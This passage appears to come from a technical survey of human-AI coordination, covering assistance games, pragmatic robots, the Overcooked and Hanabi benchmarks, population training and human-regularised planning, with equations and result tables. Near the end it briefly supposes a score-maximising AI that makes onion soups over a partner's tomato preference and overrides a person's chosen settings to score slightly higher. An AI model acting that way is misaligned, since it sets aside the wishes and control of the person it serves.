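Let σ be a plan for the robot. It consists of a first action a_R and a rule v, where v(a_H) is the plan to follow if the human does a_H. Let α_σ(s) be the value of this plan in the full state s, which includes θ. Because the human knows θ, they can calculate the value of each of their own actions:

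Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · α_{v(a_H)}(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of the robot's plan is then

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) · Q_H(s, a_H, σ),

where the sum runs over the human's actions. If the human is perfectly rational, it reduces to the largest Q_H. But π_H can be any rule that turns these values into probabilities, such as the Boltzmann rule, so the method also works for people who make mistakes.

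Suppose two turns are left in the cooking game and nothing is on the counter. The robot plans to prepare meat, then add tomatoes if the person prepared tomatoes or bread if the person did nothing. Someone who wants soup gets a reward of 1 by preparing tomatoes, because the robot then adds more tomatoes while they add bread. They get 0 by doing nothing, because soup needs four units and only two more can be added after the meat. Someone who wants a sandwich gets 1 by doing nothing, because both players then add bread, and 0 by preparing tomatoes. The method finds these responses directly from the robot's plan.

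Malik and colleagues found the same behaviour in their solution. Doing nothing would be pointless for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the person doesn't want soup. A literal human who wants soup might start with bread, which also goes into a sandwich, and the robot could not infer which dish to make.

With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard algorithm took 395 seconds and the new one 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard algorithm ran out of memory, while the new one solved games with up to six recipes in less than half a second.

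Malik and colleagues then paired simulated humans with robots designed for a different kind of human. The table shows how often each pair made the right dish in a task with three ingredients and four recipes. A "noisy" human sometimes makes mistakes.

| Actual human | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects noisy teaching | Robot expects a literal human | Robot expects a noisy literal human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
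| Teaching | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaching, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Whether the human taught made a much larger difference than whether the robot expected it. Even a robot that expected a perfectly rational literal human succeeded every time with one who taught. (Small differences in the table mean little. With a literal human, a robot that plans optimally for one can't do worse on average than a robot that expects a teacher, yet the table shows 70 and 74 per cent.)

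In a pilot study, Malik and colleagues had 12 people cook with two virtual robots and told them that one expected to be taught and the other would only observe. The robot that expected teaching was clearly more successful only in the hardest version, with five recipes, and its overall advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary, but it suggests that some people teach whether or not the robot expects it.

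### When the AI expects to be taught

A pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what they tell the AI, and a pragmatic AI interprets them that way. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combine the two in a model that borrows from research on how people teach each other. The human sees the robot's action and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule,

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)),

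where b is the robot's belief. The robot uses the same policy to interpret the action:

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ).

The two equations depend on each other. An action's value Q depends on what the robot will believe afterwards, because a robot with a more accurate belief about θ gives better help. But that belief depends on how likely the human was to choose the action under each θ, which in turn depends on Q. A solution is a human policy and a robot interpretation that are each right given the other. Fisac and colleagues call this a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. The human gets no reward for teaching itself, so they teach only as far as it helps with the task.

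They note that a game can have several equilibria, as when a person presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Suppose the right object is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and β = 3. If the robot takes blue to mean blue, the person presses the matching button 95 per cent of the time, which makes the robot's interpretation correct. If the robot takes blue to mean red, the person presses the opposite button just as often, and the robot is again correct. In a third equilibrium, the person presses at random and the robot learns nothing. People tend to settle on a focal point, an option that stands out to both sides. Here that is surely to match the colours, though the equations alone don't favour this over the reversed code.

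In one cooking task, the person wants soup, but the robot at first believes they want salad, which needs spinach. On the second turn the person does nothing. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot infers soup. A literal robot, which assumes the person acts as if alone, sees the same actions and still gets the recipe wrong.

With four recipes and β = 5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal human and a robot that interpreted the human literally. With a perfectly rational human, the figures were 100 and 71 per cent. With an unreliable human (β = 1), both pairs did badly, at 29 and 24 per cent. Both players differ between the two pairs, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from the robot's interpretation.

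The model also assumes that the human can work out what the robot believes. Fisac and colleagues expect people to estimate this from the robot's behaviour, and treat errors in those estimates as part of the noise in people's choices.

### A limit on literal interpretation

In the games so far, an AI that interprets the human literally could usually benefit from teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a game in which it can't. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

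| Person's block, then robot's | Reward if the goal is wide | Reward if the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the robot's initial probability that the person wants the wide shape. A literal human who wants it always places a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, because either order works. After seeing a block at the side, a literal-reading robot therefore believes in the wide shape with probability

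b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because the robot can't become any surer even if it assumes the person never makes a mistake. Such a ceiling appears whenever every good move for one goal is also a good move for another.

The robot should add its block at the side only if this probability is above one half, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is 0.2, the probability is at most 1/3, so the robot places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side and again completes the tall shape. Nothing the person does in this turn can produce the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the person cannot correct it in time.

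One more round of reasoning solves the problem. Imagine a person who plans for a literal-reading robot that usually picks the better action but sometimes slips. With b = 0.2 and a β of 1 for the robot, it responds to a side block with another side block 34 per cent of the time, and to a top block with another top block 12 per cent of the time. The person's options are then worth

| Person's block | If the goal is wide | If the goal is tall |
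|---|---|---|
| side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the wide shape should start at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape should start on top. A pragmatic robot that expects this can tell the goals apart after one block, and the team earns 2 whichever shape the person wants.

The argument depends on the imagined robot sometimes slipping. If it never slipped, it would always complete the tall shape, and both of the person's options would be worth the same for either goal. The more reliable the imagined robot is, the smaller the difference in value between the options. If its β is 10, the difference is only about 0.0025, and the person would need a β of more than 1,000 to pick the better option 95 per cent of the time. The theory takes a limit in which the person acts on any difference, however small. Real people might use the same signals because they seem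 natural, but probably not because they noticed such a small difference.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of best responses gives an optimal pair of policies if two conditions hold. First, the pedagogic human's best actions for each goal must not overlap with those for any other. Second, signalling the goal must not stop the team from getting as much reward as if the robot had known it from the start. They call games that meet both conditions action-separable. Their algorithm checks the conditions and finds the solution in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

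The block game meets both conditions. The paperclip game doesn't, because someone with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to make one paperclip and one staple, and three actions can't identify every value of θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games in which one action fits several goals to later work.

### If the person isn't teaching

A pragmatic robot can also go wrong if the person is literal. We can work out by how much from the block game's reward table alone. We keep b at 0.2 and assume this is also how often people want the wide shape.

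The literal-reading robot always completes the tall shape. It earns 2 with the 80 per cent of people who want that shape and nothing with the others, so it averages 1.6 whether or not people teach.

The pragmatic robot always places its block at the side, so the person's block determines the shape. If everyone teaches, the team earns 2. With literal humans, the team still earns 2 when they want the wide shape. When they want the tall one, they start at the side half the time and end up with two side blocks, so the team averages 1. The overall average with literal humans is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

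| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal-reading robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 2 | 1.2 |

If a share q of people teach, the pragmatic robot earns 2q + 1.2(1 − q), which equals 1.6 when q is one half. For any b below 1/3, the two robots break even at

q = (1 − 3b)/(1 − b).

At b = 0.1, 78 per cent of people have to teach before the pragmatic robot is worth using, and at b = 0.01, 98 per cent do. This share rises as the wide shape becomes rarer. If b is above 1/3, the two robots behave identically.

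Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove a general result about such mismatches. Let H₀ be a literal human and R₀ a robot that gives a best response to H₀. Let H₁ be a human who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and let R₁ be a best response to H₁. If U is the reward that a pair earns, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality follows directly from one of these definitions. In any game with a shared reward, interpreting a literal human as a teacher is therefore never better than interpreting a teacher literally. In the block game, the four values are 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2. The theorem isn't enough to decide which robot to build, because that also depends on how many people teach.

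To test the result on real behaviour, Milli and Dragan used data that Ho and colleagues (2016) had collected from 60 online participants. Each participant moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or subtracted 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. The others knew that another person would learn from their path, and that this learner's points would add to their bonus. Milli and Dragan had both kinds of robot infer the reward function from these paths.

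As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who weren't teaching than the literal-reading robot was with people who were. But with people who were teaching, the literal-reading robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did not show its expected advantage, even though its human model came from cognitive science and had parameters fitted to this kind of data.

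Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group didn't behave like teachers. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal-reading robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

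Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example, adapted here to cooking, that such a model can even make inference worse. Suppose in nine demonstrations, people who wanted a sandwich added bread twice and meat once, and people who wanted soup added meat twice and tomatoes four times. In Model A, soup makers add meat a third of the time and tomatoes otherwise, which matches the data exactly. Model B swaps these two probabilities, which makes the data a quarter as likely as under Model A.

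Bread and tomatoes identify the dish under either model, so only meat is ambiguous. After seeing meat, Model A gives even odds, while Model B gives soup a probability of two thirds. Two of the three people who added meat wanted soup, so Model B infers the goals better. It does so only because both models start from even odds, although soup was twice as common in the data. With the right prior, Model A would do as well as Model B. Model B's error about the human compensates here for the wrong prior, so a designer who improves only the human model can make the inferences worse.

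Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do, whether or not the human model is accurate, and so give people more control over the outcome. The block game supports this. People can get either shape from the pragmatic robot by choosing where to put their own block, but they can't get the wide shape from the literal-reading robot when b = 0.2. However, people can use this control only if they know how the robot will respond, and the 1.2 in the table is the result when they don't.

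Milli and Dragan measure how accurately a robot interprets people's existing behaviour, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask what a person could achieve with the right action. If 70 per cent of people taught in the block game too, the pragmatic robot would earn more on average for any b between about 0.13 and 1/3. But the 70 per cent figure comes from people who had a financial reason to teach, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in calculations with simulated players. Having people use a pragmatic robot repeatedly could show whether they learn its conventions quickly enough to benefit.

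### Learning a convention by playing

If a person and an AI can't predict each other, they may still develop a convention through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies this over T rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference θ_t, which may be new, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, then both see the reward, a number between 0 and 1.

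The paper measures success by assistance regret,

α · max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ r_t,

where r_t is the reward that the players actually earn in round t. The maximum is what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned in hindsight, and α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. If that pair would have earned 9,000 in 10,000 rounds, the target is about 5,690. The bounds on regret grow more slowly than T, so any shortfall per round shrinks to zero. The players may do better than the target, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

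The 63 per cent limit comes from the difficulty of the computation. An assistant's rule assigns one response to each human action, and the human chooses the action whose response best suits the current preference. Adding another response therefore helps less if the existing ones already suit most preferences. For example, suppose a person has six kinds of task and two buttons, each of which can trigger one routine. Routine A handles tasks 1 to 3, routine B handles tasks 4 to 6, and routine C handles tasks 2 to 5. A designer who starts with the routine that handles the most tasks picks C, and can then cover only five of the six tasks by adding A or B. Choosing A and B would cover all six.

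Finding the best menu is easy with three routines, but no known method does it efficiently in every large game. The paper proves that no efficient learning method can guarantee more than 63 per cent of the best menu's value in every game unless RP = NP. That equality would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, including those that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The limit applies even when the human's action only sends a signal, though particular games may be much easier.

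After each round, the human works out which pair of rules a planner controlling both players would choose, given all the preferences so far, and follows the human's half. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action, which tries out responses and tracks which ones earn the most. It has no prior, no human model and no belief about θ. Each time the human switches to a new rule, some of what the assistant has learned goes out of date, so the human's planner has to change its choice rarely and the assistant has to adapt quickly. If the players share a code beforehand, the human can use a sequence of actions to tell the assistant its new rule, so the assistant doesn't have to rediscover it.

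This assistant doesn't need a human model only because it observes the reward after every round, which the AI in the assistance games described so far cannot do. When the reward isn't observed, a user could rate every response instead, but the guarantee would then apply to the ratings, which may differ from what the user wants.

The slower guarantee, which needs no shared code, holds for any assistant learning rule that adapts to changes at the best possible rate. The human's rule is much more demanding, because a person would have to remember every past preference and repeatedly solve a planning problem for both players. Users who do what worked last time may still reach a good convention, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

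The guarantee also requires that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on how the players behave. Suppose there are five possible preferences and four human actions that serve only as signals. An opponent who chooses each preference after studying the earlier rounds can keep the players from being right more than half the time on average. In hindsight, some fixed pair of rules would have been right at least 80 per cent of the time. The guaranteed 63 per cent of that is at least 50.4 per cent, so the players fall short. The guarantee doesn't extend to users either, because even though they aren't trying to make the assistant fail, what they ask for next often depends on what it did last.

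## Building a model of the human for training

The designer has to train the AI before it meets any users. Learning by trial and error can take millions of steps, far more than people would sit through, so designers train the AI with a simulated partner. The partner's policy stands in for the human policy π_H, and the AI learns a best response to it. The AI can then fail with real people because they act differently from the simulated partner or want something that the simulation leaves out.

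### Training with copies of the AI

The easiest training partner to obtain is a copy of the AI itself. Training this way, called self-play, has produced agents that do well against human experts in games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) explains why this success doesn't carry over to cooperation. In a zero-sum game, the AI plans for its opponent's best reply, so a mistake by the opponent can only help it. In one of the paper's examples, the AI expects a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a game with a shared reward, the AI chooses a branch where the pair could earn 8, but the human makes a mistake and the pair earns 1, the worst outcome in the game.

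Two agents that train together can also settle on signals that nobody else understands. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. These agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

To measure the problem, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Both players know this reward, so the AI knows θ and lacks only π_H. The game's five kitchen layouts test different kinds of coordination. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a loop and can block each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can deliver a soup alone.

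For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between pairs of people and divided them into two sets. They trained one human model on each set using behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict a person's next action from the current state. The first model was the AI's training partner, and the second stood in for a real person in tests. Because the reward was known and the training partner reacted only to the current state, training the AI was an ordinary single-agent problem, which they solved with PPO.

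The self-play agents scored very well with themselves but much worse with the simulated person. They struggled even to match the score of a cloned model playing in their place. The same was true of agents from population-based training, in which several agents practise with one another and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The agent trained with a cloned model of a human did better than both.

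Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population-based training). In some kitchens it also did significantly better with people than people did with each other.

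Some of the self-play agent's failures were easy to see. In Coordination Ring, it usually expected everyone to walk in one direction during each part of the task, and it kept bumping into people until they gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, it used only the top one. It would wait there for the person to collect the soup while the person was filling the other pot.

Training with a human model gave a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people learn an agent's habits and work around them, which the cloned models can't do. People who noticed that the self-play agent always took the same route with a soup could stay out of its way. Because a cloned partner doesn't adapt, an AI trained with one never learns to take advantage of people's ability to do so.

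### What the recordings leave out

A cloned model is reliable only in situations that resemble its recordings. If it makes a small mistake, it may reach a situation that no recorded player was in, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. If it has a 1 per cent chance of leaving familiar situations at each step, it has about a 2 per cent chance of staying in them for a whole game of 400 steps. The cloned cooks sometimes repeated one action indefinitely, such as walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues made them act at random after three steps in the same position.

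The recordings also show people playing with other people. Someone who plays with an AI may behave differently, and the way the AI plays can lead the pair into situations that two people would never reach. Carroll and colleagues suggest having people play with the current version of the AI, adding those games to the data and retraining the human model. This process would have to be repeated whenever the AI changed much.

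Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner that searched for the best response to a human model. It did well when it had the exact model of its partner. With the other cloned model, it repeatedly got stuck in loops and could score much lower than a planner that assumed an optimal partner.

Training with a cloned human may also help because cloned players are erratic, which forces the AI to cope with a wider range of situations. This variety may matter more than whether the partner acts like a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training failed in the same way, even though it should also make an agent more robust. But they accepted that enough variety might recover most of the lost performance, in which case designers could train the AI without recordings of people.

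### A population of partners

*Fictitious co-play*, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, is meant to provide this variety. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes it as having two stages. The designer first trains several pairs of agents separately by self-play, so that different pairs may settle on different conventions, and keeps two earlier versions of each agent as less skilled partners. A pool of 36 can therefore contain 12 agents, each at three levels of skill. In the second stage, the AI plays each game with a partner drawn at random from the pool. A later variant, maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), adds a bonus for variety in the first stage.

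Separate training runs can still arrive at the same convention. To find different conventions, a designer can look for policies that score badly with each other, since two players with the same convention would usually score well together. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) builds on this idea. In its user study in Coordination Ring, the resulting agent was the only one to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The convention that plain self-play finds worked well in about half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered, and the agent needed to know other conventions for the rest.

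Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on how well each one is trained. The best published score in Coordination Ring with Carroll and colleagues' cloned humans had been 107, but fictitious co-play scored 161 when Yu and colleagues trained it themselves. MEP and their own new method scored within about four points of that. Better implementation and training made a much larger difference here than the choice among these three methods.

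### The partner's style as a hidden variable

An AI trained with a population still has to find out who it is playing with. Let z be the partner's style, which stays the same throughout a game. The hidden state is then (s, z), even though the AI can see the whole kitchen and knows the reward, and its belief about z changes in the familiar way:

b′(z) ∝ b(z) · π_z(a_H | s),

where π_z is the policy of a partner with style z. Suppose half of all partners prefer to walk clockwise around the ring and the other half anticlockwise, and each chooses the preferred direction nine times out of ten. After one clockwise choice, the AI should be 90 per cent sure that the partner prefers clockwise, and after two it should be nearly 99 per cent sure. An AI that can see only the current state has to act as if it were meeting a new partner at every step.

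Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, train a two-level network to make this inference. The upper level has a memory of the game and picks one of five or six modes of play, which they call skills. The lower level chooses individual moves to suit that skill until a learned stopping rule lets the upper level pick again. The network doesn't calculate b(z) explicitly, so its memory has to serve the same purpose.

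If the game score is the only reward, all the skills tend to end up the same. Ahmad and colleagues therefore give the lower level a bonus for making them different,

D(π(a | s, k) ‖ π(a | s)),

where k is the current skill, π(a | s) is the average over all skills, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two equally likely skills both choose clockwise 90 per cent of the time, the bonus is zero. If one chooses clockwise 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, it is about 0.37. The weight on this bonus falls from 1 to 0.05 during training, so that the score matters more and more.

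They trained their agent with 16 self-play partners and tested it with new partners, a behavior-cloned human model, and real people. The table compares the agent with fictitious co-play and HiPT, an earlier two-level method.

| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play, cloned human | HiPT, cloned human | New method, cloned human | HiPT, real people | New method, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 119 | 93 | 149 | 80 | 118 |
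| Asymmetric Advantages | 80 | 66 | 124 | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 79 | 78 | 97 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 38 | 35 | 44 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 31 | 25 | 35 | 20 | 35 |

Each of the 24 people whose results counted played with both HiPT and the new method, in random order. With people, the new method scored about 30 to 75 per cent higher than HiPT according to the table, although the improvement given in the paper's text is 22 to 47 per cent. Ahmad and colleagues give no error margins for these scores. To keep the sessions short, they left fictitious co-play out of the human study, although it was the strongest competitor when paired with the cloned human and had beaten HiPT in every kitchen.

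The competing method, fictitious co-play, may also have been undertrained. It scored 79 in Coordination Ring here after 10 million training steps, but 161 in the experiments of Yu and colleagues after 100 million. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the gap makes it hard to tell how much better the new method is. Both methods also assume that the partner's policy stays fixed during a game, whereas a real person might change direction after a few collisions.

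### The game's score and the person's own reward

In fictitious co-play, every partner is trained only to maximize the score, though some play badly or in unusual ways. Yu and colleagues show how this can fail in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where players can make onion soup or tomato soup. The tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns points faster, and every partner in the pool learned to make only onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the AI trained with these partners adds onions to the pot, and the mixture is worth nothing.

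Yu and colleagues therefore give each simulated partner a hidden reward function of its own,

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ indicates whether a particular event has occurred, such as someone picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and each w is a random weight. A partner with a large positive weight on tomatoes learns to carry tomatoes. Yu and colleagues train many such partners, each alongside an agent that tries to maximise the game score. They keep those whose event counts differ most from one another and add an equal number of MEP partners, for a total of 36. Finally, they train the AI with this pool. Without the filtering, the pool was larger but the AI did worse in two of the three kitchens they tested, apparently because of all the near-duplicates.

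Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed human policy, there is a hidden reward function that makes the policy part of an equilibrium. Even a reward that is always zero satisfies this theorem, because it makes every policy equally good for the human. The theorem therefore doesn't tell a designer which rewards to sample. The partners that appear in training depend on the events and weights the designer chooses. Choosing them requires knowledge of the game, which Yu and colleagues list as a limitation.

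They tested the method with scripted partners that were not in the pool, and then with 60 volunteers in five groups, one for each kitchen. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the AIs by helpfulness, then tried to score as many points as possible. The table gives results from the Distant Tomato kitchen. Trajectory diversity is another method that rewards variety in the pool.

| | Fictitious co-play | MEP | Trajectory diversity | Hidden rewards |
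|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a scripted partner that only adds tomatoes to pots | 16 | 20 | 23 | 278 |
| Score with people who prefer onions | 344 | 325 | 335 | 340 |
| AI's wrong additions to pots that contain tomatoes, with people | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| AI's correct additions to such pots, with people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

Training with biased partners helped the AI cooperate with people who liked tomatoes and barely lowered its score with those who preferred onions. In another kitchen, Many Orders, the AI with this training scored 383 with people, while the other three scored between 317 and 324. The volunteers clearly preferred it when they ranked the AIs after free play. In two simpler kitchens with only onions, all the methods scored about the same. With 60 people in five groups, each kitchen had only about 12 players.

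However, the AI in this method still tries to maximise the game's score. The hidden reward affects only how its partner behaves. Suppose the AI has time either to help its partner finish one tomato soup or to make two onion soups by itself, and every soup scores 20. If the partner cares only about tomato soup, an AI that maximises the score will still make the onion soups, for 40 points instead of 20. An AI in an assistance game would help with the tomato soup, because both players share the human's reward.

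The same action is best under both objectives when the AI needs the person's cooperation to score. If a person who likes tomatoes has already put two in the only free pot, the AI has little choice but to add a third. When the AI can score without the person, the designer has to decide whether the liking for tomatoes is a mistake to work around or part of θ. Yu and colleagues call it a bias, yet they also treat people's opinions of the AI as a more fundamental measure than the score. The designer can't tell from the person's behaviour, because the person would fetch tomatoes either way.

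### What people like in a partner

People may care about how the AI works with them as well as about the finished soup. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) tested this by letting people adjust an AI partner in Overcooked. During training, the AI received random extra rewards or penalties for delivering dishes, putting onions in pots and plating soup, and it could see the weight on each. A person could later set these weights to "Encourage", "Neutral" or "Discourage", and the AI would act accordingly.

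To check that the AI was a competent partner, 59 people first played with it while all its settings were hidden and neutral. They played a 45-second round with it and one with a self-play agent, then chose which they preferred. The adjustable AI scored significantly higher in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, and people's preferences followed the same pattern. In that kitchen, the AI's side does all three adjustable tasks, so the random weights did not vary how its training partner behaved.

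In the main experiment, 116 people played ten rounds in each of two kitchens and earned a bonus for each dish delivered. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with settings they could change, three with visible settings they couldn't change, three with hidden settings, and a final round with the version they chose. After every round, they rated the partner on a 21-point scale. The table shows how the ratings differed from those in the hidden-settings version, after McDonald and Gonzalez adjusted for the score, the kitchen and the settings.

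| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible settings the person couldn't change | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings the person could change | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each additional dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

People found the partner more predictable when they could see its settings, but they enjoyed it significantly more only if they could also change them. This control raised enjoyment by about as much as one extra dish did. In the final round, people were most likely to choose the version they could control. They gave lower ratings when they thought the AI was ignoring its settings, and enjoyment and perceived effectiveness dropped more if they had chosen those settings themselves.

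A reward function that counts only dishes leaves out this preference. An AI maximizing it would override someone's settings to score slightly higher, even though the person might gladly give up a dish to keep control. People's choices of settings may show such a trade-off. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, although other settings scored just as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictable partners. But each person had only three rounds to experiment in each kitchen, so some may not have known which settings would score highest.

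### Planning that stays close to human play

A designer who has recordings of people can also use planning to improve a cloned model without losing its resemblance to them. Jacob and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for this called piKL, which chooses actions with probability

P(a) ∝ π_clone(a | h) · exp(Q(a) / λ).

Here h is what the player has seen so far, π_clone is the cloned model, and Q(a) is the value a search assigns to action a. The formula describes a player who prefers better actions but starts from human habits, and λ sets how strongly the player stays tied to those habits. If π_clone gave every action equal probability, this would be the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ.

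Suppose people choose action A 80 per cent of the time, B 19.9 per cent and C only 0.1 per cent, and the search values them at 0, 1 and 2. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 59% | 40% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 74% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

At λ = 1, the player chooses the better of the two common actions more often than people do but almost never makes the strange move C. At λ = 0.1, the search result affects its choice more than human habit does.

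Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) apply this to Hanabi in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They had about 240,000 recorded games, far more than Carroll and colleagues had, and their cloned model predicted 64 per cent of human moves. They still saw two problems with training a best response to it. Cloned models tend to play worse than the people they imitate, so the AI gets little practice with strong partners. The AI may also learn odd moves that make the cloned partner play better but would confuse a person.

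Judging by the scores, the second problem seems real. Two copies of the cloned model averaged 19.7 points out of 25. An ordinary best response to the model averaged 23.2 when paired with it, which Hu and colleagues suspect is too high for so weak a partner. A real person might not react to the AI's moves as helpfully as the model does.

Their method uses the formula in three places:

- They first generate new games with λ between about 1 and 10, and train a human model on them that covers a range of skill levels. Depending on λ, two copies of this model average between 21.8 and 22.7 points.
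- The AI then learns a response to this model, with a small penalty for moves that people rarely make. When two moves have nearly the same value, it picks the more human one.
- During play, the AI searches ahead but departs from its trained policy only if another move looks much better. This should prevent serious mistakes in situations it never met in training.

Generating the new games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. Hu and colleagues then had 56 people of different skill levels each play one game with a human expert, one with an ordinary best response and one with the researchers' own AI. Nobody knew which partner was which. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

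| Partner | All 56 players | The 14 players who rated themselves experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 23.1 ± 0.6 |
| Best response to the cloned model | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 16.9 ± 2.4 |
| Human-regularised AI | 17.2 ± 1.3 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

Both AIs averaged more than the human experts, but the standard errors (after the ± signs) are large compared with the differences. Experts did much better with each other than with either AI, probably because they share a few well-known conventions. Most of them also play on websites other than the one that supplied the training data.

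This experiment doesn't distinguish the two AIs, so Hu and colleagues had experts play repeatedly with both, for 224 games in all. The human-regularised AI averaged 22.2 points and the ordinary best response 21.2 (p = 0.097). The human-regularised AI reached the full score in 32 per cent of its games, compared with 23 per cent for the best response (p = 0.058). Neither difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the expert games don't show which of the three steps was responsible for any improvement.

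### Eight models of a Minecraft builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models before choosing one for their Minecraft assistant. Two, trained with PPO and AlphaZero, tried to build the house efficiently. Three were cloned from recordings of people who built alone, with a human assistant, or both. The last three each combined one of the cloned models with piKL planning. The recordings covered only 18 episodes from five people.

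The table gives each model's prediction error for people building alone and with an assistant, and how much of the house the model finished by itself. The error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to a person's actual next action.

| Human model | Error, person alone | Error, person with assistant | Finished after 5 minutes | Finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
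| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Cloned, people alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Cloned, people with assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Cloned, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| Cloned and planning, people alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| Cloned and planning, people with assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| Cloned and planning, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
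| Real people | | | 42% | 95% |

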